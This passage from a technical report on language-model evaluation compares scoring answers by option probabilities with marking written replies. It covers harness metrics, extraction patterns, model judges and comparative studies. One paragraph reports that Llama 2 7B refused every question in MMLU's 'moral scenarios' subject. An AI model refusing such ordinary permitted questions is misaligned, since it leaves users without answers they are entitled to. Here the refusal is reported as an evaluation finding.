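With teacher forcing, the model never generates its own opening words. If it did, it could begin with a greeting, a restatement of the question or "I can't help with that", but option scoring would still mark the answer correct as long as the right letter ranks above the other letters.

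The model doesn't have to choose a label style, because the evaluator chooses it when deciding which strings to score. If the prompt asks for a bare capital letter, a model that would write "(C)", "c" or "Option C" gets the same credit as one that would follow the instruction.

The model also doesn't have to stop after the option. In EleutherAI's *LM Base Class*, the function that prepares a request tokenizes the context and the option without adding an end-of-text token. A diagram in EleutherAI's *Custom Model Backend* shows that the last position counted toward the score is that of the option's final token. A wrapper by daniellepintz (2024), which connects another model library to the harness, explicitly configures the tokenizer not to add an end marker.

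The log-likelihood of "C" is the log-probability that the reply begins with that token, whatever comes next. A model that writes "C" and stops can get the same score as one that writes "C", then an explanation, then a new question of its own. Base models often keep writing in a similar way.

When the options are numbers, the missing end marker can change which one scores highest. If the options include 2 and 20, and the tokenizer splits 20 into two digits, the probability of "2" includes the probability of replying "20". *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), which reads models' numerical choices from their token probabilities, handles this by counting a single digit only if the next token ends the reply.

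With structured formats, option scoring also misses errors before and after the answer. Suppose the required reply is `{"answer": "C"}` and the harness scores the letter after "Answer:". The score doesn't show whether the model would produce the braces and quotation marks. If the evaluator ends the prompt with `{"answer": "`, the software has supplied the opening, and the closing quotation mark and brace still go unscored.

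Listing four complete JSON objects as the options wouldn't help much either. All four contain the same punctuation, so a low probability of writing the opening brace reduces the probability of each option by the same factor. Their ranking doesn't change, so the score stays the same.

### The greedy flag in EleutherAI's harness

EleutherAI's harness already returns a partial check on format for every option, a greedy-decoding flag called "is_greedy". The wrapper by daniellepintz finds the most probable token at each of the option's positions and sets the flag to true only if all of them match the option's tokens. In the two-model example, all four flags are false for Model 1, while Model 2's flag for C is true.

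According to the source code in EleutherAI's metrics documentation, "acc" doesn't use these flags on multiple-choice questions. Another metric, "exact_match_mc", returns the correct option's flag, so Model 1 scores 0 and Model 2 scores 1. With single-token labels, acc minus exact_match_mc equals the gap derived above, and an evaluator can get both numbers from one run without generating any text.

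The "acc" metric doesn't always measure the same thing. If a task has only one continuation to score, such as the missing last word of a passage, there is nothing to compare it with. In that case acc returns the flag instead, and the model loses the point if it would have written something else.

The exact_match_mc metric still misses many format failures because it checks the reply only as far as the end of the option. A model passes even if it would write "C" and then three paragraphs. The metric also requires the exact string, so a model fails if it would write "(C)", or if its most likely token is "C" without a leading space when the harness scores the version with one.

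The metric also combines format and correctness. A question scores 0 whether the model would have written "Sure" or a correctly formatted wrong letter. To measure format alone, an evaluator can count the questions on which any option has a true flag. In the invented benchmark of 1,000 questions, exact_match_mc would be 55%, but this count would be 750, or 75%.

Finally, a flag doesn't show how close the result was. "C" gets the same flag at a probability of 0.99 as at 0.30 if no other token is more probable. The difference matters when software draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, because Model 2 would then start one reply in ten with something other than a letter.

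### Conditional and raw answer probability

Instead of recording whether the right answer came first, an evaluator can record how much probability it received. There are two ways to do this. If $c$ is the right option, they are

$$\text{conditional answer probability} = \frac{p_c}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i} = q_c$$

$$\text{raw answer probability} = p_c = M \, q_c$$

The conditional version is the right option's share of the option mass, so, like accuracy, it cannot detect a format failure. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* describes a confidence measure of this kind as removing the probability a model gives to whitespace, punctuation and the openings of reasoning. The raw version, which Qian and colleagues found very informative for small base models, keeps the option mass as a factor.

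EleutherAI's harness offers metrics based on each. Its Brier score adds up the squared errors of the options' conditional probabilities, with 0 as the best possible result, while its "logprob" metric is the logarithm of the raw probability. For the two models in the example, the various measures come out like this:

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Affected by option mass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| acc | 1 | 1 | no |
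| Conditional answer probability | 0.556 | 0.556 | no |
| Brier score | 0.27 | 0.27 | no |
| Raw answer probability | 0.05 | 0.50 | yes |
| logprob | −3.00 | −0.69 | yes |
| exact_match_mc | 0 | 1 | often |
| Option mass | 0.09 | 0.90 | |

A low raw probability can come from a small option mass or from a small share of that mass on the right answer. For example, a raw probability of 0.05 could come from Model 1, which ranks the right letter first, or from a model that has an option mass of 1 but puts nearly all of it on a wrong letter. Reporting the option mass and the conditional probability separately distinguishes these cases. These two quantities are true probabilities only if the evaluator starts from raw log-likelihoods. Qian and colleagues point out that the "raw probability" can exceed 1 after the mutual-information correction.

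Discarding the option mass can remove useful information. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely a model's result on each question correlates with its training compute. On ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when they used the raw probability of the right choice, but for only about 40% when they used the conditional probability. They attribute the drop to the wrong choices, whose probabilities also change as models grow.

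In other cases, the raw probability is misleading. Guo and colleagues examined lm-polygraph, a software library that estimates a model's confidence in its own answer, partly by asking the model whether the answer is true and reading the probability of the word "True". On MMLU questions, three Qwen3 models gave "True" and "False" a median combined probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁰, because they were about to write something else, usually an answer letter. The raw probability of "True" was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

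Dividing by the sum of the two words' probabilities raised the probability of ranking a right answer above a wrong one to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance, and to 0.86 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. So even when the two words have very little total probability, their relative probabilities can contain information about what a model knows. But they don't always, since the readers' forecasts in the same study stayed at chance after the same division.

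### How to read an option mass

Option mass seems to depend more on the form of the prompt than on what the model knows. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this by showing six models, including several versions of GPT-3, different parts of MMLU questions. Listing the options without the question raised the average option mass from 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised it by only about 3 percentage points, but raised accuracy by about 12 points. With lettered options and one solved example, every model put nearly all of its probability on the letters.

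However, higher option mass sometimes came with lower accuracy. Across the prompts that Wiegreffe and colleagues tried on MMLU, the rank correlation between the two was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, but −0.84 for curie, a small base version of GPT-3. Curie was most accurate with the prompts that left out the options, and those prompts also gave the lowest option mass.

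Low option mass in a cloze prompt may not indicate a format failure, because the probability outside the list can include correct answers worded differently from the listed options. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this effect.

*DataDecide* (2025) studied how to choose training data from small experiments. For most of the small models it tested, the total likelihood of all the options, adjusted for length, was at least as good a guide to that choice as any other metric. The paper suggests that a high total may mean the model was exposed to the subject in training, since even the wrong options tend to be relevant to the question.

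Option mass is easier to interpret with answer letters, but it doesn't determine what the model will write. If four letters have a probability of 0.15 each, the option mass is 0.60, yet the model would write "Sure" under greedy decoding if that token had the remaining 0.40. A letter at 0.20 can also be the most probable token when the option mass is only 0.25. Guo and colleagues therefore record the most probable token as well as the option mass, and treat a median mass below 0.5 as a warning sign.

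*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* uses a stricter threshold, flagging results with a total below 0.90. Its total includes only the five most probable tokens because the models' providers return no others. A model that spreads its probability over many permitted numbers can therefore fall below the threshold without breaking the format.

An inequality from Wiegreffe and colleagues helps to decide when the missing probability matters. They were concerned with synonyms, and showed that these can't overturn the chosen option if the probability outside the list is smaller than the lead of the first option over the second:

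$$1 - M < p_{\text{first}} - p_{\text{second}}$$

The same arithmetic applies to the two models at the start of this section. Model 2 puts 0.10 of its probability outside the letters, and C leads A by 0.30, so C would still be the more likely answer even if all of those other replies ended up choosing A. Model 1 puts 0.91 outside the letters, and C leads by only 0.03. After "Sure" or "The", it could name any of the four options, so the point it earns for C may not reflect the answer it would give.

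## How written answers are marked, and how correct ones are lost

To find out which answer a model would give, an evaluator has to let it finish its reply and then mark the text. This takes several steps, and a correct answer can lose credit at any of them.

### From prompt to mark

In the written-answer format of EleutherAI's harness, called "generate", the model is asked to end its response with "The best answer is [answer_letter]". The harness extracts only the letter, so a reply to the H2O question could explain the chemistry for three sentences, end with "The best answer is B", and get the point.

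The wording of the instruction can change how well a model answers. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested two instructions on 36 open-weight models. One asked the model to end its response with "Final answer: X", and the other asked for only that line, which left no room to work through the problem. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, the models averaged 73.6% with the first instruction and 43.1% with the second.

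A careless instruction can also stop a model from answering. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. The prompt for one benchmark, CyberMetric, contained the placeholder "ANSWER: X", which caused two models to return mostly empty replies, one to copy the placeholder, and one to continue the instructions. Foundation-Sec, a small cybersecurity model among these four, scored 1.0%, while the unaffected models had a median of 91.9%. All four gave valid responses once the auditors removed the placeholder.

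A model writes until it produces its end marker, reaches the token limit, or produces a stop sequence, which is a string that makes the software cut off the reply. RedSage-Bench used a line break as its stop sequence. Qwen3.6, an Alibaba model that reasons before it answers, produced a line break while reasoning, so the software cut it off before it answered, and it scored 0.0%. It scored 85.9% when Berriche and colleagues let it finish and removed the reasoning before extracting the answer.

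SecEval, another benchmark, allowed only five tokens per reply. The service the auditors used to run OpenAI's GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so it rejected every request. The benchmark's script then searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few by accident, and scored the model at 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

Extraction usually relies on regular expressions, which are patterns describing the strings to look for in a text. For *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 to cover the ways eight small models stated a letter, such as "Answer: (A)" and "correct answer is A". Their software tries the patterns in order and keeps the first match.

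Where the software searches in the reply also matters. One task in CTI-Bench asks for a coded severity rating on the last line, but the benchmark's script takes the last such code anywhere in the reply. Reading only the last line gave a different result from the script's method for 30.4% of the replies in which at least one of the two found a code.

The last step for each question is to compare the extracted answer with the key. RedSage-Bench has several rules for doing this, with none marked as official. Primus-Merged, another small cybersecurity model, scored 0.3% under exact match, which requires the whole reply to equal the right answer. The same replies scored 80.0% under prefix match, which only requires them to begin with it. In most cases, the model had apparently written the right letter and then added more text. Prefix match can also mark wrong replies as correct, since a literal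 version would accept a reply that begins with "Although" when the key is A.

Finally, the software averages the marks, and the result depends on how it treats replies without a recognizable answer. On one task, CTI-Bench left them out of the average. Gemma-4, an open-weight model from Google, gave 1,000 replies on that task, and the script found a recognizable answer in two. Both were right, so the model scored 100%. Counting the other 998 as wrong would have given it 0.2%. When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with standardized settings and used a model to mark the replies, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

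### Right answers that score zero

The table shows eight ways a reply can contain the right answer and still get no credit. Most of the invented examples answer the question about H2O, where B is correct, and the number example has 1/2 as its key. In a parse failure, the extraction step finds no answer. In a matching failure, it finds something, but the comparison with the key fails.

| Case | Sample reply | Rule that gives it zero | Type of failure |
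|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational preamble | Sure! B | The whole reply must equal "B" | matching |
| Option text instead of the letter | The best answer is water. | A letter must follow "The best answer is" | parse |
| Wrong label style | The best answer is (b). | The letter must be a bare capital | parse |
| Missing or altered final phrase | So the correct option is B. | The reply must contain "The best answer is" | parse |
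| Markdown around JSON | `{"answer": "B"}` inside a code block | The parser accepts only bare JSON | parse |
| Equivalent number in another notation | Final answer: 0.5 | The text must equal "1/2" | matching |
| Truncation | H2O is water, so the best answer | The token limit cuts the reply off before the letter | parse |
| Two candidate answers | The best answer is A. No, the best answer is B. | The first match counts | matching |

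A different rule would recover the answers from most of these replies, but some rules would change the type of failure. Berriche and colleagues print the code of an extractor they used for comparison. If it finds no explicit answer line and no line with a single letter, it takes the first character of any line that starts with A, B, C or D, unless a closing bracket follows the letter. As printed, the code would record "Certainly! The substance is water" as answer C. The results would then show a wrong answer, with no sign of a formatting problem.

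Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave Llama-3 1B, a small Meta model, a passage about identity and asked what "ISA" stood for. The model correctly named Identity Structure Analysis in a long sentence but left out the required phrase "Final answer:", so the pattern found no match. Falcon-3 7B solved a geometry problem correctly and ended with the required phrase, but put the number 45 in a LaTeX box. The comparison with the plain 45 in the key failed, even though the evaluators used Math-Verify, a tool designed to recognize equivalent mathematical expressions.

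Code fences around JSON are common, but removing them doesn't always make a reply valid. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic with prompts that specified a JSON structure and limits on its contents. Of 3,997 replies, 1,126 failed the automatic check, 681 of them because they began with a code fence. After Verma stripped the fences, 327 of the 681 (48.0%) passed. Most of the others contained a text field that was too long.

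Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the failures, so these totals mostly describe that one model. More than half of its fenced replies had a second fault, while 37 of the 41 fenced replies from Claude Sonnet 5 passed once the fence was removed. The error message for a fenced reply mentioned only the unreadable JSON. When Haiku retried after this message, it often dropped the fence but still exceeded a length limit that the message hadn't mentioned. It used up all its attempts in 24 cases, each ending with a field that was too long.

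Verma checked only whether the replies met the specification, so some of the failures may also have had wrong content. But at least one had reasonable content. A GPT-5.6 model, asked for an identifier for an entity whose name was a street address, returned "888_7th_avenue", which failed because the specification required identifiers to begin with a letter.

A reply that gives several answers can be wrongly marked correct as easily as it can be wrongly marked incorrect. Molfese and colleagues show a reply to a question about the function x³ + 2x² − 9x − 18, in which the model declared each of the four options correct in turn. Option A, that the function has three real zeros, is right, because the expression factors into (x + 2)(x − 3)(x + 3). A rule that takes the first match extracts A and gives full credit, while a rule that takes the last match extracts D and gives none. A person would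 probably not accept the reply, because the model never chose between the options.

### How much parsing and matching each cost

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured both kinds of failure on 15 benchmarks covering multiple choice, questions about a given passage, and mathematics with free-form answers. Every model wrote up to 2,048 tokens with greedy decoding and had to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. A regular expression extracted the text after that phrase.

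Nemotron-Super-v1.5, an NVIDIA model, compared each reply with the reference answer to determine which replies were actually correct. Eleven people independently labeled a random sample of the replies, 3,212 labels in all, and 97.5% of their labels agreed with the model's. Of the 80 disagreements, about a third involved ambiguous replies, 19% were reading errors by the people, and 17% were errors by the model. The model's labels are therefore a reasonable standard for measuring differences of 10 or 20 points, but less so for differences of one or two.

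The table shows how much accuracy changed when the pattern-based rules did the marking instead, in percentage points.

| Model | Benchmarks | Total change | From parsing | From matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | mathematics | −5.4 | −0.8 | −4.6 |
| Qwen-3 32B | multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Qwen-3 4B | multiple choice | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 |
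| Gemma-3 27B | questions about a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3 1B | multiple choice | −0.9 | −2.6 | +1.7 |

Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points, nearly all because the extraction step found no answer. It did worst on MATH, a set of competition problems, where 92.1% of its replies had no readable final answer and it lost 73.1 points. The NVIDIA model found the right final answer in replies that the pattern could not read, so Llama-3 70B must usually have finished the problem and stated the result in some other way, rather than being cut off. Larger models generally made fewer formatting errors, but Llama-3 8B did much better than the 70B model, with 18.5% of its MATH replies unreadable.

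Qwen-3 32B almost always wrote the required phrase on multiple-choice questions, but it still lost 23.8 points, 23.3 of them in the comparison with the key. The published pattern captures everything on the line after "Final answer:", so a reply ending in "Final answer: B) Water" would parse and then fail to equal "B". Replies of this kind may account for the loss. They break the instruction to give only the letter, but a slightly better extraction rule would accept them, so the marking is at least as much at fault as the model.

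SmolLM2 1.7B, a small model from Hugging Face, is an even more extreme case. On ARC Easy, the pattern found an answer in nearly all of its replies, but the model lost 79.2 points in matching. An evaluator who checked only the parse failure rate would have missed this loss.

For questions about a passage, the rules compared answers using ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. It penalizes extra words, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute much of Gemma-3's loss to wordy answers that followed the format. The positive numbers in the table mean the pattern also credited some replies that the NVIDIA model had judged wrong.

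Such losses can change how models rank. Qwen-3 32B fell by an average of 17.6 places among the 36 models on multiple choice. Gemma-3 4B, whose score hardly changed, rose by 6.2 places because other models lost points.

A model can have a high rate of parse failures and still lose few correct answers. On a 2024 mathematics competition of 30 problems, none of Llama-3 1B's replies had a readable final answer, but the model lost only 3.3 points, or one problem, because it had got the other 29 wrong.

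Sometimes an unreadable reply contains no answer to recover. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) trained a small Llama model on two logic exercises, translating sentences into formulas and constructing counterexamples, then tested it on a third task, choosing which of six conclusions followed from some premises. After the training, the model's accuracy on the third task fell from 36.7% to 21.3%. The share of replies that settled on an option fell from 97.3% to 61.0%, while accuracy among those replies fell only from 37.7% to 35.0%.

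The trained model had carried over the style of its exercises. It often repeated the six conclusions or wrote long chains of steps without choosing an answer. A more tolerant extraction rule would not have helped, because these responses contained no answer to extract. The model may still have been able to rank the six options about as well as before, and option scoring would detect that ability, but a user who needed an answer would have got one less often.

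### Looser patterns

The cheapest remedy is to accept more ways of stating an answer. Evaluators can add patterns for "(b)" and "the correct option is", strip Markdown before extraction, and convert fractions to decimals before comparison. They can also apply new rules to saved replies without running the model again. (Constrained decoding, which prevents the model from choosing tokens that break the format, works on the reply itself.)

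Adding more patterns doesn't solve the problem for models that write freely. Molfese and colleagues had four people read 1,000 replies to questions from a corrected subset of MMLU and note which option, if any, each reply chose. They compared these readings with the results of the 18 patterns and of xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. The table gives the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 100 when agreement is perfect.

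| Prompt | 18 patterns | xFinder (8B) | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required answer format | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| No required format | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |

When answers must follow a set format, pattern matching marks them nearly as well as people do. When the models reason step by step, people still agree with one another, but both automatic methods get noticeably worse. Long replies mention several options, so a loose pattern is more likely to match the wrong one. In the cybersecurity benchmark SECURE, the extractor took the first option letter it found. Primus-Merged, which tended to answer with explanations instead of letters, scored 48 points below comparable models.

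### Models as extractors and judges

An extraction model such as xFinder can read sentences that no pattern covers. It should also report when a reply contains no valid answer, but Molfese and colleagues found that it rarely does. They built 1,000 replies whose reasoning supports one option but whose last line names another, and 1,000 that argue for several options. The larger version of xFinder flagged 1.9% of the first set and 10.9% of the second as having no valid answer. A smaller version flagged less than 1% of each set.

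Not all of these are clear errors. If a reply argues for Europe but ends with "Answer: B. Africa", many markers would take the last line as the answer. Choosing one option from a reply that endorses several is harder to defend.

The extraction model can also answer the question itself. To test this, Molfese and colleagues wrote replies that didn't commit to any option. With one version of these replies, on questions from ARC, the larger xFinder model returned a letter 67.6% of the time. Of those letters, 82.3% were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so the model had evidently used its own knowledge of science. An evaluator relying on it would have credited the tested model with answers it never gave.

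A judge, unlike an extractor, also sees the reference answer and decides whether the reply is right. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge 486,620 replies. They instructed it to copy out the model's answer, without correcting or improving it, before giving a verdict. One reply from Meta's Llama-3.3 mentioned the right category of software weakness early on, then contradicted itself repeatedly and never settled on a category. The judge recorded no answer and marked the reply wrong, while a pattern that searched the whole text might have marked it correct.

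The auditors agreed with all 80 verdicts in a random sample. They also checked 120 difficult cases, where the judge had found no answer or had disagreed with a regular expression, and found that the judge was right on 113. Its mistakes included crediting an answer the model had not committed to and missing one the model had given. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with 99.6% of the verdicts on the replies both judged. The first judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models under test. Its score was 0.22 points higher when it judged itself than when Claude judged it, too little to change its rank.

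Not every model is good enough for this job. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared several marking methods with the labels from the NVIDIA model. The table shows the percentage of each method's verdicts that matched those labels.

| Benchmark | Pattern-based rules | Qwen-3 0.6B | Qwen-3 14B | JudgeLM 33B | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.1 | 50.2 | 98.6 | 66.6 | 98.5 |
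| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 67.0 | 75.2 | 80.9 | 31.8 | 88.2 |
| GSM8K | 94.4 | 71.2 | 99.0 | 44.3 | 98.8 |
| MATH | 73.3 | 58.7 | 93.6 | 45.5 | 93.7 |

The smallest judge did worse than the pattern-based rules on three of the four benchmarks. JudgeLM, a family of models trained specifically for evaluation, did worse on all four. Letting the Qwen and Gemma judges reason before giving a verdict didn't make them more accurate.

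Another approach is to use a language model only to standardize the answer's format, and have a program mark it. In the formula task of Rabern and colleagues, GPT-4o rewrites the reply in standard notation, for instance when a model writes "&" for the logical "and". A theorem prover then checks whether the formula is logically equivalent to the reference. This extraction step was accurate in 98–99% of cases. The approach works only in fields where a program can test equivalence.

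### Trained encoders

The last column of the table shows the method that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues propose. They trained an encoder, a model that classifies text but doesn't write it, with 210 million parameters. The training data was about a million replies, each with its question, its reference answer and a label of right or wrong. The encoder marks a reply in about 200 milliseconds on a laptop processor and performs nearly as well as judge models many times its size.

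Its training labels came from the same NVIDIA model that labeled the test, so part of its high agreement may come from having learned to mark answers as that model does. In some cases, it also made more mistakes than the pattern-based rules. On a 2025 mathematics competition, its verdicts on replies from Ministral-3 3B, a small model from Mistral, matched the labels for 17 of the 30 problems, while the rules matched for 24.

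An evaluator could save computation by using the encoder only when the pattern finds no answer. On multiple-choice questions, this raised agreement with the labels from 88.8% to 90.5%, but using the encoder on every reply raised it to 97.7%. On questions about a passage, the figures were 73.0%, 75.2% and 89.2%. Most marking errors therefore occurred when the pattern had found an answer, so a fallback for parse failures couldn't correct them.

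None of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks in the audit treats output format as part of the ability it measures, so a judge that tolerates format errors suits them. But such a judge, like option scoring, leaves format failures out of the score. A benchmark that uses one still needs to count those failures separately and report strict accuracy next to substantive accuracy.

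## What happens when the same models are scored both ways

Several studies have scored the same models on the same questions twice, once from the option probabilities and once from written answers. Option scoring can overstate or understate how well a model does when it writes its answers, and sometimes both happen with the same model on the same benchmark.

### Chat models in 2024

*My Answer is C* tested six chat models, three from Meta's Llama 2 family and three from Mistral. On MMLU, the prompt included the instruction to choose an option and "only give a single letter". One score used the probabilities of the option letters at the start of the reply. For the other, the models wrote replies with greedy decoding, and a trained classifier recorded the option chosen in each reply, however it was worded.

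| Model | Option-scored accuracy | Written accuracy | Written choice differs from top-scored letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9 | 41.0 | 51.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.2 | 47.6 | 35.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 51.2 | 52.0 | 15.1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 10.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65.9 | 66.3 | 9.0% |

Option scoring underestimated the accuracy of all six models, by 0.4 to 7.4 percentage points. Llama 2 7B's accuracies under the two methods are only 6.1 points apart, even though the methods gave different choices on more than half of the questions. Many of those differences must have been between two wrong answers, or correct answers gained on some questions must have offset those lost on others.

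Although option scoring underrated Llama 2 7B on MMLU as a whole, it overrated the model on "moral scenarios", one of the benchmark's 57 subjects. The questions ask whether short descriptions of behavior are morally wrong. The model refused every one of them, so its written answers earned no marks. Option scoring still gave it some marks because it always counts the most probable letter as the model's answer.

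These results depend on the classifier's accuracy. In a check on opinion questions, a classifier of this kind identified the chosen option in 99% of replies, compared with 55% for simple string matching. With string matching, the measured accuracy of written answers on MMLU might have been low enough to make option scoring seem to overstate the models' performance.

The opinion questions were 414 survey items on public issues, each presented with its options in ten different orders. They have no right answers, so neither method can overstate a model's accuracy, but the two methods often produced different opinions for the same model. For Llama 2 7B, the mismatch reached 66.2%, largely because the model often refused to answer. When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", option scoring recorded C as Llama 2 70B's opinion about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the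 prompt had no example and told the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly over the options.

In *Beyond Probabilities*, Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024) compared models' written answers with option scoring based on either the option letters or the full option text. They tested ten base and chat models on MMLU, on TruthfulQA (questions designed to draw out false answers) and on Belebele, a multilingual reading test. The table shows accuracy for three of the chat models.

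| Model | Benchmark | Written | Letters | Full option text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 40.0 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | TruthfulQA | 60.5 | 55.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | MMLU | 55.5 | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | TruthfulQA | 55.6 | 35.8 | 34.6 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 47.2 | 36.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | TruthfulQA | 33.2 | 21.7 | 24.7 |

On MMLU, scoring the full text of each option overrated nine of the ten models, by 5.7 to 11.6 points, while scoring the option letters overrated five and underrated five. On TruthfulQA, scoring the full text underrated seven models, by as much as 33.5 points. A plausible reason is that many of its wrong options are popular misconceptions in familiar wording, which gives them a high probability as text. On Belebele, scoring the letters overrated nine of the ten models.

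Both studies tested Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Its written accuracy was nearly the same in both (41.0% and 40.0%), but its letter-scored accuracy was 34.9% in *My Answer is C* and 41.3% in *Beyond Probabilities*. The written choice differed from the top-scored letter on 51.4% of questions in *My Answer is C* and 18.6% in *Beyond Probabilities*. *Beyond Probabilities* read the letter probabilities after the words "The correct answer is", where a letter is a natural next token. The prompt in *My Answer is C* ended with "Answer:", after which a chat model might well begin with "Sure". The prompts also differed in other ways, but much of the mismatch may come from where the software read the probabilities.

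*Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a smaller study that tested four models on irony, metaphor and other non-literal language, with 20 to 40 questions for each of seven phenomena. Tsvilodub and colleagues read the written answers themselves, so extraction errors probably had little effect. Scoring the option labels gave the highest accuracy for three of the models, making them look better than their written answers did. For the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, written answers did slightly better. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that because no method was best for every model, researchers are free to pick whichever one gives the result they want.

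### Newer models and cheaper substitutes

The two methods can also give almost the same accuracy. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model does worse on MMLU when the prompt assigns it a persona such as "You are a migrant". They scored Llama 3.1 8B both ways on 100 questions from each of 18 subjects, with 12 personas. Averaging their published scores over all personas and subjects gives 58.9% for written answers and 59.5% for option scoring.

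Option scores varied less between personas, with an average standard deviation of 1.3 points compared with 2.0 for written answers. *My Answer is C* found the reverse for five of its six models, whose written choices were more stable when the options changed order. The studies varied different parts of the prompt, so neither method is steadier in general. Sorokovikova and colleagues also parsed by hand any replies that contained extra text, so Llama's written score doesn't show whether it ignored the instruction to write only a letter.

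Developers would like to use option scores instead of slower written tests during training. *From Understanding to Generation* examined this substitution with eight base models of one to seven billion parameters. It added wrong options to four benchmarks that normally require written answers, then compared scores on the multiple-choice and written versions at successive checkpoints. With plausible wrong options, the average correlation between the scores was 0.71 for school arithmetic, 0.87 for trivia and 0.86 for programming. Multiple-choice evaluation took about one thirty-fifth of the time on average.

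These correlations support using option scores to see whether a model is improving. They don't show whether the scores overstate its performance, because two scores can rise together and still be 30 points apart. A variant that takes even less compute, which used only the log-likelihood of the right answer, failed on some tasks. On trivia, its correlation with written accuracy was −0.58, so the right answers tended to become less probable as the models got better at writing them.

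The most informative recent comparison comes from the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, who scored eight open-weight models both ways on RedSage-Bench and marked the written replies under several rules. In the table, the tolerant rule searches the reply for an answer letter, while exact match accepts only the bare answer.

| Model | Option-scored | Written, tolerant rule | Written, exact match |
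|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 86.6 | 45.7 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2 | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3.3 | 84.8 | 85.1 | 61.3 |
| GPT-OSS | 26.7 | 25.5 | 0.1 |
| Primus-Nemotron | 84.1 | 85.9 | 84.2 |
| Primus-Merged | 73.8 | 79.0 | 0.3 |
| Foundation-Sec | 74.4 | 78.2 | 79.1 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 10.8 |

RedSage-Qwen3, a small cybersecurity model, is the clearest example of a hidden format failure. Its option score was about a point below its tolerant written score, so option scoring slightly underrated its knowledge. But only 10.8% of its replies consisted of the right answer and nothing else. The right answer came first in 86.0% of replies, so the model usually wrote the correct letter and then kept writing. Option scoring therefore greatly overstated how often a program that needs a bare letter could use its replies.

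The auditors removed the benchmark's line-break stop sequence for these runs. That stop sequence might have prevented some of the extra text. Developers can add one to a product, so this kind of format failure may be easy to fix.

Option scoring inflated Gemma-4's score by 40.9 points, but the audit doesn't isolate the cause. The exact-match score shows that Gemma-4 rarely wrote the right answer alone, and the tolerant rule gave it only about half the credit that option scoring did. On another benchmark in the audit, some of its replies were just one number repeated. That looks more like a failure to generate coherent text than a right answer in the wrong format.

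Qwen3.6 shows the opposite pattern, with an option score 26.7 points below its written score, probably in large part because only the written answers benefit from its reasoning. But on MMLU-CS, a set of 100 MMLU questions, the same model scored 80% with option scoring and 57% in writing. So whether option scoring gives a model a higher or lower score than written answers can depend on the benchmark. Option scoring gave the lower score for six of the eight models on RedSage-Bench, while on MMLU-CS it gave the higher score for six and the same score for two.

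The two methods can also agree when both scores are wrong. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored about 26% on RedSage-Bench with both methods, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But it scored 86.4% on CyberMetric, another multiple-choice cybersecurity benchmark, so both RedSage-Bench scores are probably too low.

The size and direction of these gaps also depend on which kind of option scoring a study uses. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared letters with cloze prompts on 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Both layouts are forms of option scoring, so no model wrote an answer. Average accuracy without examples was as follows:

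| Benchmark | Letters | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (science) | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 58.1 | 65.6 |

Suppose a model with these average scores got 60% on ARC Challenge when it wrote out its answers. The letter layout would overstate that score by about 18 points, and the cloze layout would understate it by about as much. On HellaSwag, the letter layout would understate the score and the cloze layout would overstate it. Including as many as ten solved examples in the prompt narrowed the differences between layouts but often didn't remove them.

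### Pruned and unlearned models

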